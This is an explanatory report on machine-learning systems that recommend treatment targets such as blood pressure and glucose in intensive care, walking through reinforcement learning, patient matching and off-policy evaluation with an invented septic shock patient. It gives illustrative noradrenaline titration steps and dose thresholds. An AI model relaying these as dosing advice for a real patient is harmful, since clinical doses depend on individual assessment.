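# Machine-learning decision support that recommends treatment targets in intensive care, with clinicians setting the dose

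## Targets, doses and who sets them in intensive care

Intensive care units treat patients whose lungs, circulation or other organs have failed or are close to failing. Much of the work is keeping measured quantities, such as blood pressure, at levels the patient's body can no longer maintain. The target is the level or range that clinicians aim for, and the intervention is what they do to reach it, such as giving a drug at a certain dose, giving a volume of fluid or adjusting a machine setting. Researchers have built many machine-learning systems to advise on this treatment, and most of those that make recommendations recommend an intervention. A smaller group, called target recommenders, output only the target, such as a blood pressure of 65 to 70, and leave drugs, doses and timing to clinicians. Their developers have mostly evaluated them on the records of past patients, so most of the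 reported benefits are estimates rather than trial results.

### A patient in septic shock

An invented patient, a 70-year-old woman with a long history of high blood pressure, has pneumonia that has led to sepsis. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international guideline on the condition, defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). In septic shock the circulation also fails, and the risk of death is higher. Her blood pressure has dropped, and fluid through a drip has not restored it. A ventilator moves air in and out of her lungs, and a pump delivers the drug noradrenaline into a vein. A thin tube in an artery at her wrist connects to the monitor above the bed.

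The number on that monitor that matters most for the pump is her mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a whole heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). From an ordinary reading of two numbers, one can approximate it as

MAP ≈ diastolic + (systolic − diastolic) / 3,

so 90 over 50 comes to about 63. Organs need pressure to drive blood through them. The brain and kidneys can keep their own flow steady over a range of pressures, but below a threshold that Prescott and colleagues put at roughly 60 mmHg, blood flow to the organs falls in line with MAP.

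Her second target is for SpO2, the blood's oxygen saturation in per cent, as estimated by a sensor on the skin. Staff raise or lower it mainly by changing how much oxygen the ventilator delivers. In its summary, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) gives 90 to 96 per cent as the panel's usual practice in sepsis with acute lung failure. Brunkhorst, Adamzik and colleagues (2025) suggest 92 to 96 per cent for ventilated patients in the German guideline, *S3-Leitlinie Sepsis*. SCCM cautions that the sensor is less reliable in patients in shock and in people with darker skin, so their readings may be some way off.

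The third target is blood glucose, which often rises in severe illness and can be lowered with insulin. SCCM recommends starting insulin once glucose reaches 180 mg/dL (10 mmol/L), but the doctor still has to choose the range to keep it in afterwards.

### From the order to the dose

Noradrenaline (norepinephrine in American usage) is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, a review of early sepsis treatment, explains that the drug also moves blood from the veins back towards the heart, which in some patients increases the amount the heart pumps. MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026), in *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, name damage to the heart muscle and to tissues starved of blood as its main risks, so staff have reason to give only as much as the patient needs.

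Patients respond differently to the same dose, so staff find the dose this woman needs by titration, adjusting it repeatedly in small steps according to her measured response. Suppose the order is a MAP of 65 to 70 mmHg and the monitor reads 58. The nurse raises the dose from 0.10 to 0.12 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The pressure settles at 62 within a few minutes, so the nurse raises the dose another step and stops when the pressure reaches 67. If the pressure later drifts up to 75, the nurse lowers the dose.

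Usually, a doctor orders the target range and a nurse titrates the dose towards it. MacKay and colleagues followed 66 patients in an Edinburgh unit in early 2024, for up to 72 hours each. All 66 had a MAP target in their notes, and the bedside nurse knew it in 62 cases. Doctors changed the target in only 10 patients. The target is written down and seldom changes, while the nurse adjusts the dose as the patient's condition changes. Even so, pressures in Edinburgh strayed both above and below the target.

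Not all units divide the work this way. *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock* describes a unit where the target was 65 to 70 mmHg and the treating physician decided on the dose within that target. If a noradrenaline dose above 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute could not hold the pressure, the team added a second vasopressor, vasopressin. An order for a target thus leaves open which drug to give, how much to give, when to add another, and whether fluid would work better.

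### Four kinds of output

Software can enter this chain at several points, and the point of entry determines how much remains for people to do.

The least intrusive output is a risk prediction, which gives the probability of an event or warns that it is coming. UMD Right Now, the University of Maryland's news site, describes a model that warns of an imminent fall in MAP below 60 mmHg while a vasopressor is running. In live testing it flagged all 26 such episodes, a median of 22 minutes ahead, but that is a small sample and the figure doesn't include false alarms. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features* reports a model that predicts whether the circulation will stabilise soon after a patient starts on a vasopressor. The model separated patients moderately well, but much of its performance came from the early course of MAP, which the nurse can already see,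 and it improved little on simpler models. With either system, the clinician has to decide how to respond to the prediction.

STRIVE-MAP, which Festor and colleagues built for patients with sepsis, recommends a target for mean arterial pressure (MAP). It compares the patient with similar past patients and estimates the expected benefit of different MAP levels, in bands of 5 mmHg. For the woman with pneumonia, it might recommend 70 to 75 mmHg, without specifying a drug or pump rate.

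A dose recommender suggests an amount of drug or fluid. The sepsis system in *medR* (2026) chooses among five bands of fluid volume and five bands of vasopressor dose. A clinician then accepts or rejects the suggestion, and someone sets the pump. Some designs compute both a target and a dose. *A risk-aware individualized blood pressure target to avoid hypotension in surgery* (2026) proposes a method for the operating theatre that estimates a patient's response to noradrenaline from a few minutes of MAP readings. It then finds the lowest target that keeps the predicted risk of low pressure under a chosen limit, and gives a matching initial dose and infusion rate. If no target meets the limit, it returns the decision to the clinician. Although the paper's title mentions only a target, this report counts the method as a dose recommender because it outputs a drug and an amount.

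Closed-loop systems adjust the noradrenaline infusion in response to the MAP, without approval of each change. *A risk-aware individualized blood pressure target to avoid hypotension in surgery* reports that in randomised trials they have shortened the time patients spend with low pressure. All the closed-loop systems the paper reviews work towards a fixed target. They do nearly the reverse of a target recommender, since the software finds the dose for a target set from outside.

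| Output | Who chooses the target | Who chooses the dose | Who changes the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk prediction | Doctor | Doctor or nurse | Nurse |
| Target | System proposes, doctor decides | Doctor or nurse | Nurse |
| Dose | Often nobody explicitly | System proposes, clinician decides | Nurse |
| Closed loop | Clinician, in advance | System | System |

The entry "often nobody explicitly" means that a dose recommender may go straight from the patient's data to an amount of drug that its model associates with survival, without specifying a target pressure. The clinician then cannot tell whether the system is, in effect, aiming at 65 or at 80. In all four arrangements, people still have to watch the patient and step in when the treatment is not working. With a closed loop, this is most of what they still do.

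### State, action, reward and policy

Many systems that recommend treatment use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program derives a rule for making a series of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) explains the field's vocabulary to clinicians.

The state is a description of the patient at one moment. For the woman on the ventilator at two o'clock, it might contain her age, her high blood pressure, a MAP of 61, her latest blood results and the oxygen setting. The action is what the decision-maker chooses then, and it influences the state at three o'clock. The reward is a number, and training maximises its total over the whole course of treatment. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol that can use far more detail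 about the individual patient.

Choosing the reward is difficult because survival, the outcome patients care about, is recorded only once per patient, perhaps 90 days later, and is weak evidence of whether any single decision was a good one. Catling, Nagendran and colleagues, in *Data-driven decision support for individualised cardiovascular resuscitation in sepsis*, describe how some developers turned to quicker signals, such as a change in an organ-failure score, at the risk of rewarding something that makes no difference to the patient's eventual outcome. These programs also usually learn only from records of past treatment, which don't show what would have happened under a different decision.

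Mathematically, an action can be a dose, a machine setting or a treatment target. In *medR*, five bands of fluid and five bands of vasopressor give 25 possible actions, all of them doses. For ventilation, the actions in the same work are machine settings. Weng and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues review, instead had their program choose a target every hour from 11 ranges of blood glucose for patients with sepsis. The action did not include the insulin needed to reach that target. The reward was plus 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and minus 100 if not.

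A nurse can set a pump to an exact rate, but clinicians can't set a patient's glucose directly. They give insulin, measure glucose and correct the dose, and the patient may or may not end up in the target range. The benefit that Weng and colleagues estimated therefore depended on physicians being able to keep glucose in the range the program recommended.

Most studies in this literature concern dosing. Liu and colleagues found 21 studies of reinforcement learning in critical care from 2010 to 2019. Sixteen dealt with dosing, four with the timing of an intervention or the choice of a drug, and one, by Weng and colleagues, with a target. Catling and colleagues searched up to September 2021 for systems that guide circulatory treatment in sepsis and found 26 that used reinforcement learning, all of which recommended fluids and vasopressors. STRIVE-MAP also uses a reward, which combines survival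 in hospital and organ recovery, but it does not search for a new policy. It estimates how patients fared at each pressure under the treatment that clinicians actually gave.

### One guideline target, many patients

A system that computes a target for each patient is only worth having if the standard target does not suit everybody. The standard for mean arterial pressure (MAP) is fairly clear. Prescott and colleagues recommend an initial target of 65 mmHg for adults with septic shock, rather than a higher one. They add that staff cannot hold a pressure at exactly 65, so a range within about 5 mmHg is reasonable. The recommendation is strong, meaning that it should apply to most or all such patients, and the panel rates the supporting evidence as moderate certainty. For patients aged 65 or older, the 2026 edition of the guideline adds a suggestion of 60 to 65 mmHg. This suggestion is conditional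 and based on low-certainty evidence, so clinicians have more room to adapt it to the patient's circumstances. Both draw on randomised trials that compared higher with lower targets, and both cover only the initial target, not what the pressure should be later, such as on the third day.

The woman with pneumonia is 70, so she falls under the lower range, but her high blood pressure may be a reason to aim higher. MacKay and colleagues interviewed 18 consultants in Edinburgh, and 16 agreed that patients with chronic hypertension may need a higher target because their bodies are used to higher pressures. One would aim for around 70 mmHg but conceded that the evidence was limited. Another would set 60 mmHg for a patient over 65 in septic shock, though half the consultants gave age no weight. Twelve used 65 mmHg as their standard target and six used something else. Several doubted that a pressure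 target should govern treatment so strictly when other signs of blood flow were good.

The Edinburgh doctors set more uniform targets than their stated views implied. Of the 66 patients, 53 started with a target of 65 mmHg. Among the 24 with chronic hypertension, 17 had a target of 65, four had a higher target and three had a lower one. The study covered a single unit, and only three patients had sepsis as their main diagnosis, but the results suggest that doctors who believe in individual targets may lack a method for choosing them.

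Patients differ in their usual blood pressure. A MAP of 65 mmHg is 13 per cent below normal for someone whose usual MAP is 75, and 32 per cent below for someone whose usual MAP is 95. *A pilot multicenter randomized controlled trial on individualized blood pressure targets* measured this shortfall in 37 patients on vasopressors. The median was 18 per cent in patients given standard targets and 7 per cent in those whose doctors aimed for the patient's pressure before the illness. Clinicians can therefore narrow the gap, but the trial was too small to show whether doing so saves lives or kidneys, and a person's usual pressure may not be the best one in shock.

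A system could therefore help choose the target, but it could also recommend the wrong one. If a dose recommender wrongly predicts how strongly the woman will respond to noradrenaline, it will propose the wrong dose. A target recommender doesn't predict this response, and the nurse finds the dose by watching the monitor. But if the system proposes 80 mmHg for a patient who would have done better at 65, the nurse will still titrate carefully towards 80.

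## How a target is computed from past patient records

A target recommender computes its target, 65 or 80 mmHg for the woman with pneumonia, from the records of patients whom other doctors treated years earlier. Its developers must choose how to describe the patient at each moment, which targets to consider, how to score patients' outcomes, and how to pick a target from those scores. Changing any of these choices can change the recommendation for the same patient data.

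### A glucose target for every hour

In *Representation and Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Glycemic Control in Septic Patients* (2017), Weng, Gao and colleagues aimed to give clinicians a reference value for blood glucose that would vary with the patient's condition. To their knowledge, nobody had previously used reinforcement learning to find better target laboratory values. They left out insulin partly to avoid modelling each patient's response to it, and partly because the recorded dose times were sometimes wrong.

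The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Weng and colleagues kept adults with sepsis, used only each person's first admission to intensive care, and removed patients with more than 10 per cent of their values missing. This left 5,565 patients. They divided each patient's data into one-hour steps and accepted glucose readings only from arterial or venous blood because other kinds are less accurate.

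The description for each hour covered age, other illnesses, vital signs, many blood results, and whether the patient was on a ventilator or a vasopressor. It also covered the patient's glucose history, including diabetes and any earlier episodes of high or low readings. Weng and colleagues included the glucose history partly to reduce confounding, since without data on diabetes the system might attribute a difference in survival to a glucose level when diabetes had caused it. Liu and colleagues count 128 variables in all.

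With so many variables, hardly any two patient-hours are alike, so Weng and colleagues compressed the variables with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The first half reduces the 128 numbers to 32, and the second tries to rebuild the original 128 from those 32. Training reduces the rebuilding error, so the 32 numbers come to hold the information most useful for rebuilding. An added penalty makes the autoencoder "sparse" by keeping most of the 32 near zero for any one patient. Good rebuilding doesn't guarantee a good choice of glucose target, because a variable that matters a great deal for glucose but contributes little to the overall error could get lost.

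The clustering algorithm k-means then grouped similar compressed patient-hours into 500 clusters. The woman's state at two o'clock is therefore one of 500 cluster numbers, and everyone in her cluster gets the same recommendation. A patient who is improving can share a cluster with one who is getting worse, except where a variable such as an earlier episode of low glucose carries some of their history.

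Weng and colleagues defined the "action" as whichever of 11 glucose ranges the patient was actually in, regardless of the level the doctor had been aiming for. The system therefore learned how patients fared at a given level, and its developers assumed that patients would fare the same when their clinicians aimed for that level.

To score the ranges, the program first works out from the records how often patients in a given cluster, with glucose in a given range, moved to each of the other clusters an hour later. It then computes

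Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + 0.9 × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

Here s is the patient's present cluster, a is a glucose range, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of being in cluster s′ an hour later. V(s′) is the value of cluster s′, the expected total reward from there on. R is the immediate reward, which is zero until the end of the patient's record, when it is plus or minus 100.

Suppose patients in the woman's cluster with glucose between 140 and 160 mg/dL moved to a cluster worth 30 points in 70 per cent of cases and to one worth minus 10 in the other 30 per cent. The score for that range is 0.9 × (0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 10), or 16.2. If patients at 160 to 180 split evenly between the same two clusters, that range scores 9, and the program prefers 140 to 160. (These figures are invented.)

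The values of the next clusters depend on which targets patients get there, so the program calculates them repeatedly. It starts with some policy, computes the value of every cluster under it, and switches each cluster to its highest-scoring range. It repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing. This procedure, called policy iteration, produces one glucose range for each cluster. Weng and colleagues estimated that following the final policy could lower 90-day mortality from 31 to 24.7 per cent if clinicians hit the targets.

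The factor of 0.9 makes distant outcomes count for less. With hourly steps, a reward of 100 counts as about 8 points if it is a day ahead and about 0.05 if it is three days ahead. For a patient with a long stay ahead, the choice between two glucose ranges may therefore rest on very small differences. Weng and colleagues rescaled the scores before reporting them, which makes them easier to read but leaves their order unchanged.

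The 500 clusters and 11 glucose ranges make 5,500 combinations, and the patient records will be spread unevenly across them. Few people in a cluster of stable patients, for example, will have had glucose in the lowest or highest ranges. The program picks the range with the highest score, and Weng and colleagues describe no minimum number of patient-hours required for a range. A range with little data can score highest because a few patients happened to survive.

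Later work on glucose used a different learning method or none at all. Lee's *Artificial Intelligence and Individualized Optimal Glycemic Target in ICU Patients* describes a model that sets one target per day and updates its estimates from one recorded step to the next. The range it recommended most often was 120 to 139 mg/dL, below the 140 to 180 that Lee gives as the current guideline. *HbA1c-based personalization of glucose management in critical illness* uses a much simpler rule based on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous months. The paper reports no significant difference in estimated mortality between that rule and usual care.

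### Matching a patient to similar patients

STRIVE-MAP, the system for blood pressure in sepsis, bases its target on comparison with similar patients. Its developers appear to have published only a conference abstract, which Guideline Central (2026) lists among the sepsis research at SCCM's March 2026 congress in Chicago. The abstract outlines the method but does not list the inputs, give the reward formula or define a similar patient.

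Festor and colleagues describe each patient in detail (deep phenotyping), then find matches in past records and estimate the reward for each MAP band. The comparison runs in real time, so the recommended band can change as the patient's condition changes. The system produced targets for 26,606 patients in MIMIC-IV, a later American database, and 8,794 in an Austrian one, covering an average of about two days per patient.

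Matching systems generally put every measurement on a common scale and compute a distance between patients. Two people of the same age, with similar lactate (a blood marker that rises in shock) and the same ventilator settings, are close together. The system keeps the closest cases and ignores the rest. Developers have to decide how much each variable counts towards the distance and how far apart two patients can be and still count as similar. If the limit is too wide, a patient with a history of high blood pressure will be matched with some people who have no such history and may do well at pressures that are too low for her. Narrowing the limit may leave hardly any matches.

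Even a large database can contain few patients who closely resemble the one being treated. *Association between different MAP levels and 30-day mortality in sepsis patients* used data on 14,031 patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,305 had a MAP of 60 to 65 mmHg on the first day. The study matched all but four of these 1,305 to patients with a higher pressure and a similar propensity score, which is a patient's estimated probability of being in one group rather than the other, given their characteristics. This matching yields one average comparison for the whole group, but a system that advises on one patient needs cases that resemble that patient. If one in twenty of the 1,305 did, the system would have about 65 people in that MAP band. Using hourly data would add more rows, but they would come from the same 65 people.

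### Evaluating what clinicians did

Festor and colleagues call their method "behaviour policy evaluation" and contrast it with learning a treatment strategy. The behaviour policy is the rule, written or unwritten, that clinicians in the records followed. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) defines the value of a policy as the total reward expected from following it. One could estimate this value directly by treating many patients under the policy and averaging the results. The records already contain those results for the clinicians' own policy. No patients have been treated under a new policy, so its value has to be estimated from records of patients treated under a different one, which is called off-policy evaluation.

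Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Weng and colleagues' program scores a glucose range for two o'clock as if the patient will also get the highest-scoring range every hour after that. The score may therefore depend on a long sequence of ranges that no patient in the database had. Festor and colleagues stop at evaluation, so their estimate for a MAP band does not depend on such a sequence.

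*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes a model of how clinicians treated sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis. The model's developers derive candidate policies from it and compare them with policies produced by reinforcement learning. Because the candidate policies start from observed practice, doctors can more easily see where a recommendation departs from what they usually do.

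Festor and colleagues say that their design avoids "untested AI recommendations", which is true in a limited sense. If the system only averages the results of matched patients, it can't recommend a MAP of 110 mmHg that none of them had. But a doctor who aims for the best-scoring band every hour is following a new policy that combines parts of past treatment. Similar patients may have spent an afternoon at 75 to 80 mmHg without any of them going through the whole series of targets that the system would recommend over two days. The lower mortality that Festor and colleagues associate with pressures in the recommended band is also estimated from records, and no patients have yet been treated on the system's advice.

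The recommendations also differ from practice most of the time. The patient's actual MAP was in the recommended band in 16.0 per cent of observations in the American data and 14.3 per cent in the Austrian data. In the remainder, the system favoured a lower pressure about as often as a higher one. Evaluating clinicians' practice can produce this disagreement because the system ranks bands by how well patients did in them, not by how often clinicians kept patients there. The agreement rates are also close to chance, since picking at random among six equally common bands would match practice about 17 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean STRIVE-MAP's choices are random, but the agreement rates alone can't show that it has found real differences between patients.

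STRIVE-MAP appears to take its bands from the pressures patients had rather than the ones their doctors ordered. If so, it shares a problem with the glucose system, because ordered and actual pressures can differ considerably. Khanna (2018), in *Defending a mean arterial pressure in the intensive care unit*, cites a septic shock trial in which doctors aimed for 65 to 70 mmHg in one group and the average pressure came out above 70. In a database, many of those patients would count as cases of 70 to 75. If a system then finds that 70 to 75 is best and recommends it as a target, and staff overshoot as they did in the trial, the patient will end up in the next band up.

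### Choosing among five bands

In this invented example of the final choice, the system finds 391 past patients similar to the woman with pneumonia and groups them by MAP band. Each patient has a reward between 0, for dying in hospital, and 100, for surviving with full organ recovery. The last two columns adjust the average rewards for the number of patients in each band.

| MAP band (mmHg) | Similar patients | Average reward | Adjusted, k = 10 | Adjusted, k = 30 |
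|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–65 | 90 | 58 | 58.5 | 59.2 |
| 65–70 | 140 | 62 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
| 70–75 | 110 | 66 | 65.7 | 65.3 |
| 75–80 | 45 | 65 | 64.6 | 64.1 |
| 80–85 | 6 | 74 | 67.0 | 64.6 |

A system that picks the band with the highest simple average reward recommends 80 to 85 mmHg based on six patients. If one of them, whose reward was 90, had died, the average would drop from 74 to 59 and the band would fall to fourth place. The same death in the 70 to 75 band would lower that band's average by less than one point.

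Developers can guard against this with a minimum number of patients. If a band needs at least 30, the top one drops out and the system recommends 70 to 75. Another way is to pull each average towards the overall average of all 391 patients, which is 62.7, and to pull harder when a band has few people in it:

adjusted reward = (n × band average + k × overall average) / (n + k),

where n is the number of patients in the band. The setting k works as if the developers had added k imaginary patients with the overall average to every band. With k at 30, the system recommends 70 to 75. With k at 10, it still recommends 80 to 85. The woman is the same in both cases, and a doctor who saw only the recommended band would have no idea that a setting had decided it. Festor and colleagues' abstract includes neither a minimum number of matches nor an adjustment of this kind, though the system may well have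 one.

The next problem is the near-tie between 70 to 75 and 75 to 80, whose averages are one point apart. Outcomes in intensive care vary widely, so assume a standard deviation of 35 points within each band. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far it would typically vary by chance, is then

35 × √(1/110 + 1/45) ≈ 6 points.

The one-point lead therefore means very little. The four-point lead of 70 to 75 over 65 to 70 is also smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points. To reduce the standard error of the difference between two bands to half a point, the system would need about 9,800 similar patients in each. That is a large fraction of the 26,606 patients for whom STRIVE-MAP produced targets in the American data, most of whom would not be similar to her.

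Policy iteration, as Weng and colleagues use it, returns only the top-scoring range, even if another scores almost as well. Festor and colleagues give no rule for near-ties. If a system always shows only the top range, a slightly different blood result could move the recommendation from 70 to 75 at two o'clock to 75 to 80 at three, and staff would adjust the drug for no good reason. It would be more useful to report both ranges as about equally good, or to show the doctor all five averages with the number of patients each is based on.

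### Missing values and unusual patients

Blood results arrive every few hours at best, so any system that works hour by hour has to fill gaps. Weng and colleagues filled them by drawing a straight line between the measurements on either side. If lactate was 4 at two o'clock and 2 at eight, the value for five o'clock becomes 3. This works on old records, but a program running at the bedside at five o'clock wouldn't have the eight o'clock result yet. It would need another way of filling gaps, and its inputs would differ from the ones it learned from. If the same method also filled gaps in the glucose readings, some of the glucose levels that the program treated as actions were estimates too.

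Removing patients with many missing values creates another mismatch, because the system learns from thoroughly tested patients but may have to advise on one who arrived an hour ago with few results. Missing values can also carry information, since doctors often skip a test because they are not worried. In a matching system, the method used to fill in missing values affects which past patients count as similar. If the woman's lactate is missing and the system inserts the average, it will match her to moderately ill patients, even if she is in severe shock. Festor and colleagues' abstract does not cover missing data.

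*Personalized and real time hemodynamic management in critical care* (Meng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes DynaCEL, a system that recommends targets for heart rate and systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a blood pressure reading. It treats each time point after admission as a separate group of patients, so it doesn't mix one patient's sixth hour with another's third day. The later groups are bound to be smaller, because patients leave or die. Incomplete records remain a problem, according to IU School of Medicine's *Using AI to identify personalized heart, blood pressure rates* (2025).

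Rare patients are harder to handle than missing values because no calculation can supply the absent cases. Dose recommenders also have this problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) advises caution about using its policy in patients with high organ failure scores, partly because the records may have held too few of them. Doctors might want advice most for these patients. *Can machine learning personalise cardiovascular therapy in sepsis?* raises the related concern that such systems may work poorly in new patient populations.

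In Weng and colleagues' design, k-means assigns every patient to the nearest of the 500 clusters, however far away that cluster is. A woman with sepsis late in pregnancy would get a glucose target that looked as well founded as anyone else's, though perhaps nobody in her cluster was pregnant. A matching system can count the patients within its distance limit and give no target when there are too few. Festor and colleagues report how many patients received a target from STRIVE-MAP, but not whether the system ever withheld one.

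## Whether past records can show that a target helps

The reported benefits of the glucose system and STRIVE-MAP are estimates from the records of patients whose doctors had never seen a recommendation. These estimates depend on assumptions about why patients differed, and some of these assumptions are harder to defend for a target than for a dose.

### The reported benefits

Weng and colleagues estimated the 24.7 per cent mortality for their glucose policy from past records, because nobody had followed the policy. They first calculated the expected return, meaning the total reward a policy should earn, for the glucose levels in the records. They then drew a curve relating that return to the share of patients who died, calculated the return of the learned policy, and read its mortality off the curve. The average return rose from 8.75 for the recorded glucose levels to 32.49 for the learned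 policy, which lowered the estimated mortality from 31.08 to 24.75 per cent.

The curve fits the care patients actually received, under which 31.17 per cent died, but it may not fit a new policy. Patients with high returns in the records were probably already less ill, yet the method assumes that raising a patient's return by changing their glucose would lower mortality as much as the curve implies. The learned policy's estimated return is also likely to be too high, because it is calculated from the top score in each cluster, and chance has often inflated those scores.

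The result also depends on how the program represents patients. When Weng and colleagues used the original variables instead of the compressed ones, the estimated mortality under the learned policy was 27.29 per cent. Compressing the variables therefore accounts for about 2.5 percentage points of the 6.3-point reduction in estimated mortality they report.

Festor and colleagues compared periods when a patient's MAP was in the band STRIVE-MAP recommended, about one observation in six or seven, with periods when it was not. After adjustment, patients in the band had lower odds of dying in hospital. The odds ratio was 0.87 in both the American data (95 per cent confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90) and the Austrian data (0.83 to 0.92).

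Odds are deaths divided by survivors, so if 20 per cent of patients died without alignment, an odds ratio of 0.87 would mean about 18 per cent died with it. The confidence intervals are narrow because the two databases together cover about 1.75 million patient-hours. But these intervals account only for chance, so if the comparison is biased, more hours of the same data will narrow them without removing the bias.

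### Weighted importance sampling

The usual way to evaluate a new policy on old records is to find patients whose treatment happened to match it. Weighted importance sampling does this and corrects for the fact that some kinds of patient matched more often than others. Each patient i gets a weight

wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the patient's state at time t and aₜ is the action in the records. The new policy would choose that action with probability π, and clinicians chose it with probability b. The symbol ∏ means that the program multiplies the ratios for all the time steps. The estimated value of the new policy is then

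V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the patient's total reward.

Suppose a policy recommends a MAP of 70 to 75 mmHg for two consecutive hours. Patient A was in that band for both hours. From the records, an estimated 50 per cent of similar patients were in it in the first hour and 40 per cent in the second, so her weight is 1 / (0.5 × 0.4), or 5. Patient B was also in the band for both hours, but his probabilities were 50 and 80 per cent, so his weight is 2.5. Patient C left the band in the second hour and gets a weight of zero. If A survived, with a reward of 100, and B died, with a reward of 0, the policy's estimated reward is (5 × 100 + 2.5 × 0) / 7.5, or about 67. Patient A counts twice as much as B because patients like her were in the band less often, so she represents more people.

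The estimate is only right if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In every state, clinicians must also have sometimes done what the policy recommends, or there are no patients in that state to reweight. Finally, the developers have to estimate b well, because an error in it carries through the whole product.

Long stays make the method impractical for a policy that recommends one band every hour. If patients were in STRIVE-MAP's band 16 per cent of the time, and each hour were independent of the last, about one patient in 60,000 would match the policy for six hours in a row, and the American dataset has fewer than half that many patients. Blood pressure doesn't change at random from hour to hour, so more patients would match than this estimate suggests, but the average patient has about two days of data to match. Longer steps help somewhat.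 The sepsis example in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* uses four-hour steps, so two days of data require 12 ratios instead of 48.

Weng and colleagues did not use importance sampling. They left a "doubly robust" evaluation for future work. This method combines importance weights with a model that predicts outcomes, and it gives the right answer in large samples if either part is correct. It doesn't help if both parts omit the same important variable.

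### Marginal structural models

Festor and colleagues used a marginal structural model, which also relies on weights but does not need patients who followed the recommendations throughout. It is designed for cases where treatment and illness influence each other over time. For the woman with pneumonia, the pressure at two o'clock may affect her lactate at three, which may affect how staff manage her pressure afterwards and also predicts whether she will die. An ordinary regression mixes the effect of pressure with that of illness if it leaves out lactate, but if it includes lactate, its estimate omits any benefit the earlier pressure had by lowering lactate.

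The model deals with lactate in the weights and leaves it out of the final comparison. In a standard form, with Aₜ equal to 1 when the patient is in the recommended band at time t and 0 otherwise, the weight is

wᵢ = ∏ₜ P(Aₜ | earlier A) / P(Aₜ | earlier A, L up to t),

where L stands for the confounders, the variables that influence both alignment and death. Take 1,000 patient-hours, of which 400 have high lactate and 600 have low lactate. Patients are in the band in 10 per cent of the high-lactate hours and 20 per cent of the low-lactate hours, which gives 40 and 120 aligned hours. High lactate therefore makes up only a quarter of the aligned hours, although it makes up 40 per cent of all hours. The overall alignment rate is 16 per cent, so the weights are 0.16 / 0.10 = 1.6 for the high-lactate hours and 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8 for the others. The weighted counts are 64 and 96, and high lactate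 is back at 40 per cent.

In the reweighted data, the developers fit a simple model such as

log odds of death = β₀ + β₁ × (share of hours in the band).

The odds ratio is e raised to the power β₁. Festor and colleagues do not give their exact formula, but any such model has to assume how the effects of hours in the band add up. They conclude that following the STRIVE-MAP policy was associated with lower mortality than observed practice. Hardly any patients can have been in the recommended band for their whole stay, so that conclusion depends on using the model to extrapolate from partial to full agreement with the policy.

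The conditions are much the same as for importance sampling. L must include all the confounders at every hour, patients of every kind must sometimes be in the band and sometimes outside it, and the models used to calculate the weights must be correct.

### Confounding by severity

Sicker patients tend to have lower blood pressure and to need more noradrenaline, and they die more often. An analysis that accounts for only part of their illness will wrongly attribute some of the deaths it causes to their blood pressure or their drugs. Epidemiologists call this confounding by severity.

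The Japanese OPTPRESS trial randomly assigned patients aged 65 or older with septic shock to a target MAP of either 80 to 85 or 65 to 70 mmHg. Yokoyama, Hayasaka and colleagues (2026) later analysed 476 of these patients in *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality* and found that 18 had not reached their assigned range within 24 hours. At the start, these 18 had a median MAP of 48 mmHg, compared with 58 for the whole group, and a median lactate of 8.15 mmol/L, compared with 3.90. A database that stores only measured pressures would count them as patients with low pressure, whatever target their doctors had ordered.

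Among patients who reached the range, those who took at least 12 hours had about 1.5 times the adjusted odds of dying compared with those who got there within an hour. This may be because slow correction of low pressure harms organs, or because patients who respond slowly to treatment are more ill. The randomised comparison in the same trial showed no survival benefit from ordering the higher pressure.

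Careful matching doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Association between different MAP levels and 30-day mortality in sepsis patients* reports that, after matching, 30-day mortality was 25.4 per cent in patients whose first-day MAP averaged above 65 mmHg and 32.6 per cent in those at 60 to 65. The groups were similar in age, lactate, organ-failure scores and dozens of other respects. Five other statistical adjustments gave broadly the same result.

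That is a difference of 72 deaths per 1,000 patients. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* pooled three randomised trials and estimated 12 fewer deaths per 1,000 with higher targets, with an interval from 43 fewer to 24 more. The matching study discusses a British trial in older patients in which 41.0 per cent of those with a target of 60 to 65 mmHg had died by day 90, compared with 43.8 per cent under usual care. Its explanation for the conflict is that patients in the trial's lower group averaged 66.7 mmHg, above their assigned range. This may have narrowed the contrast in the trial, but there is another likely reason for the conflict. Fewer than one in five patients in either matched group was on a vasopressor, so the study largely compared patients by whether their own circulation kept them above 65 mmHg, which doctors cannot prescribe.

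### One pressure, several treatments

Both estimation methods assume that a treatment level means the same thing for everyone who has it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* sets out this assumption, called consistency, as

Y(a) = Y whenever A = a.

Here A is the level the patient had, Y is the outcome, and Y(a) is the outcome the patient would have had if someone had set the level to a. How the patient reached that level must make no difference to the outcome. This is roughly true for a dose of noradrenaline, but not for a MAP of 80, which one patient may have without treatment, another after several litres of fluid, and a third on a dose of noradrenaline high enough to endanger the heart.

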